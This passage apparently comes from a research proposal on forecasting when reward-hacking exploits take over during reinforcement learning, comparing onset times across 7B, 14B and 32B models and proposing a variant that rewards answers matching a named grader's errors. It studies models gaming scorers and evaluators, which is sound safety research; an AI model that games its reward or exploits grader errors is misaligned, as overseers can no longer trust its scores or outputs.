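The published predictions should give a range for each onset and state which policy will reach half of the outputs first when both earn the reward. They should also include a simple baseline prediction that the larger models will have the same onsets as the 7B model. If most of the 14B and 32B medians fall within their ranges and the fitted trend is more accurate than the baseline, the results would support predicting onset times from models about a fifth of the size for this family and recipe. Repeating the study with another family and another planted exploit would show whether the method works more widely.

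The experimenter could include gaming that depends on an evaluator model by adding a version like the capital-city quiz. This version would have several graders that make different errors, and would reward only answers that match the errors of the grader named in the prompt. With the same seeds and one condition, it would take another 40 runs.

A study that stops at 32B is still far from frontier scale, but a developer can measure some of the missing quantities without a full training run. Before training, the developer can sample the frontier model to estimate its honest success rate and the rate of each exploit common enough to appear in the sample. Testing those exploits on the real scorer shows how often it accepts them. The developer can then run the small experiments at these rates instead of guessing them. However, measuring how many rewards the frontier model needs before an exploit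 takes over requires training it.
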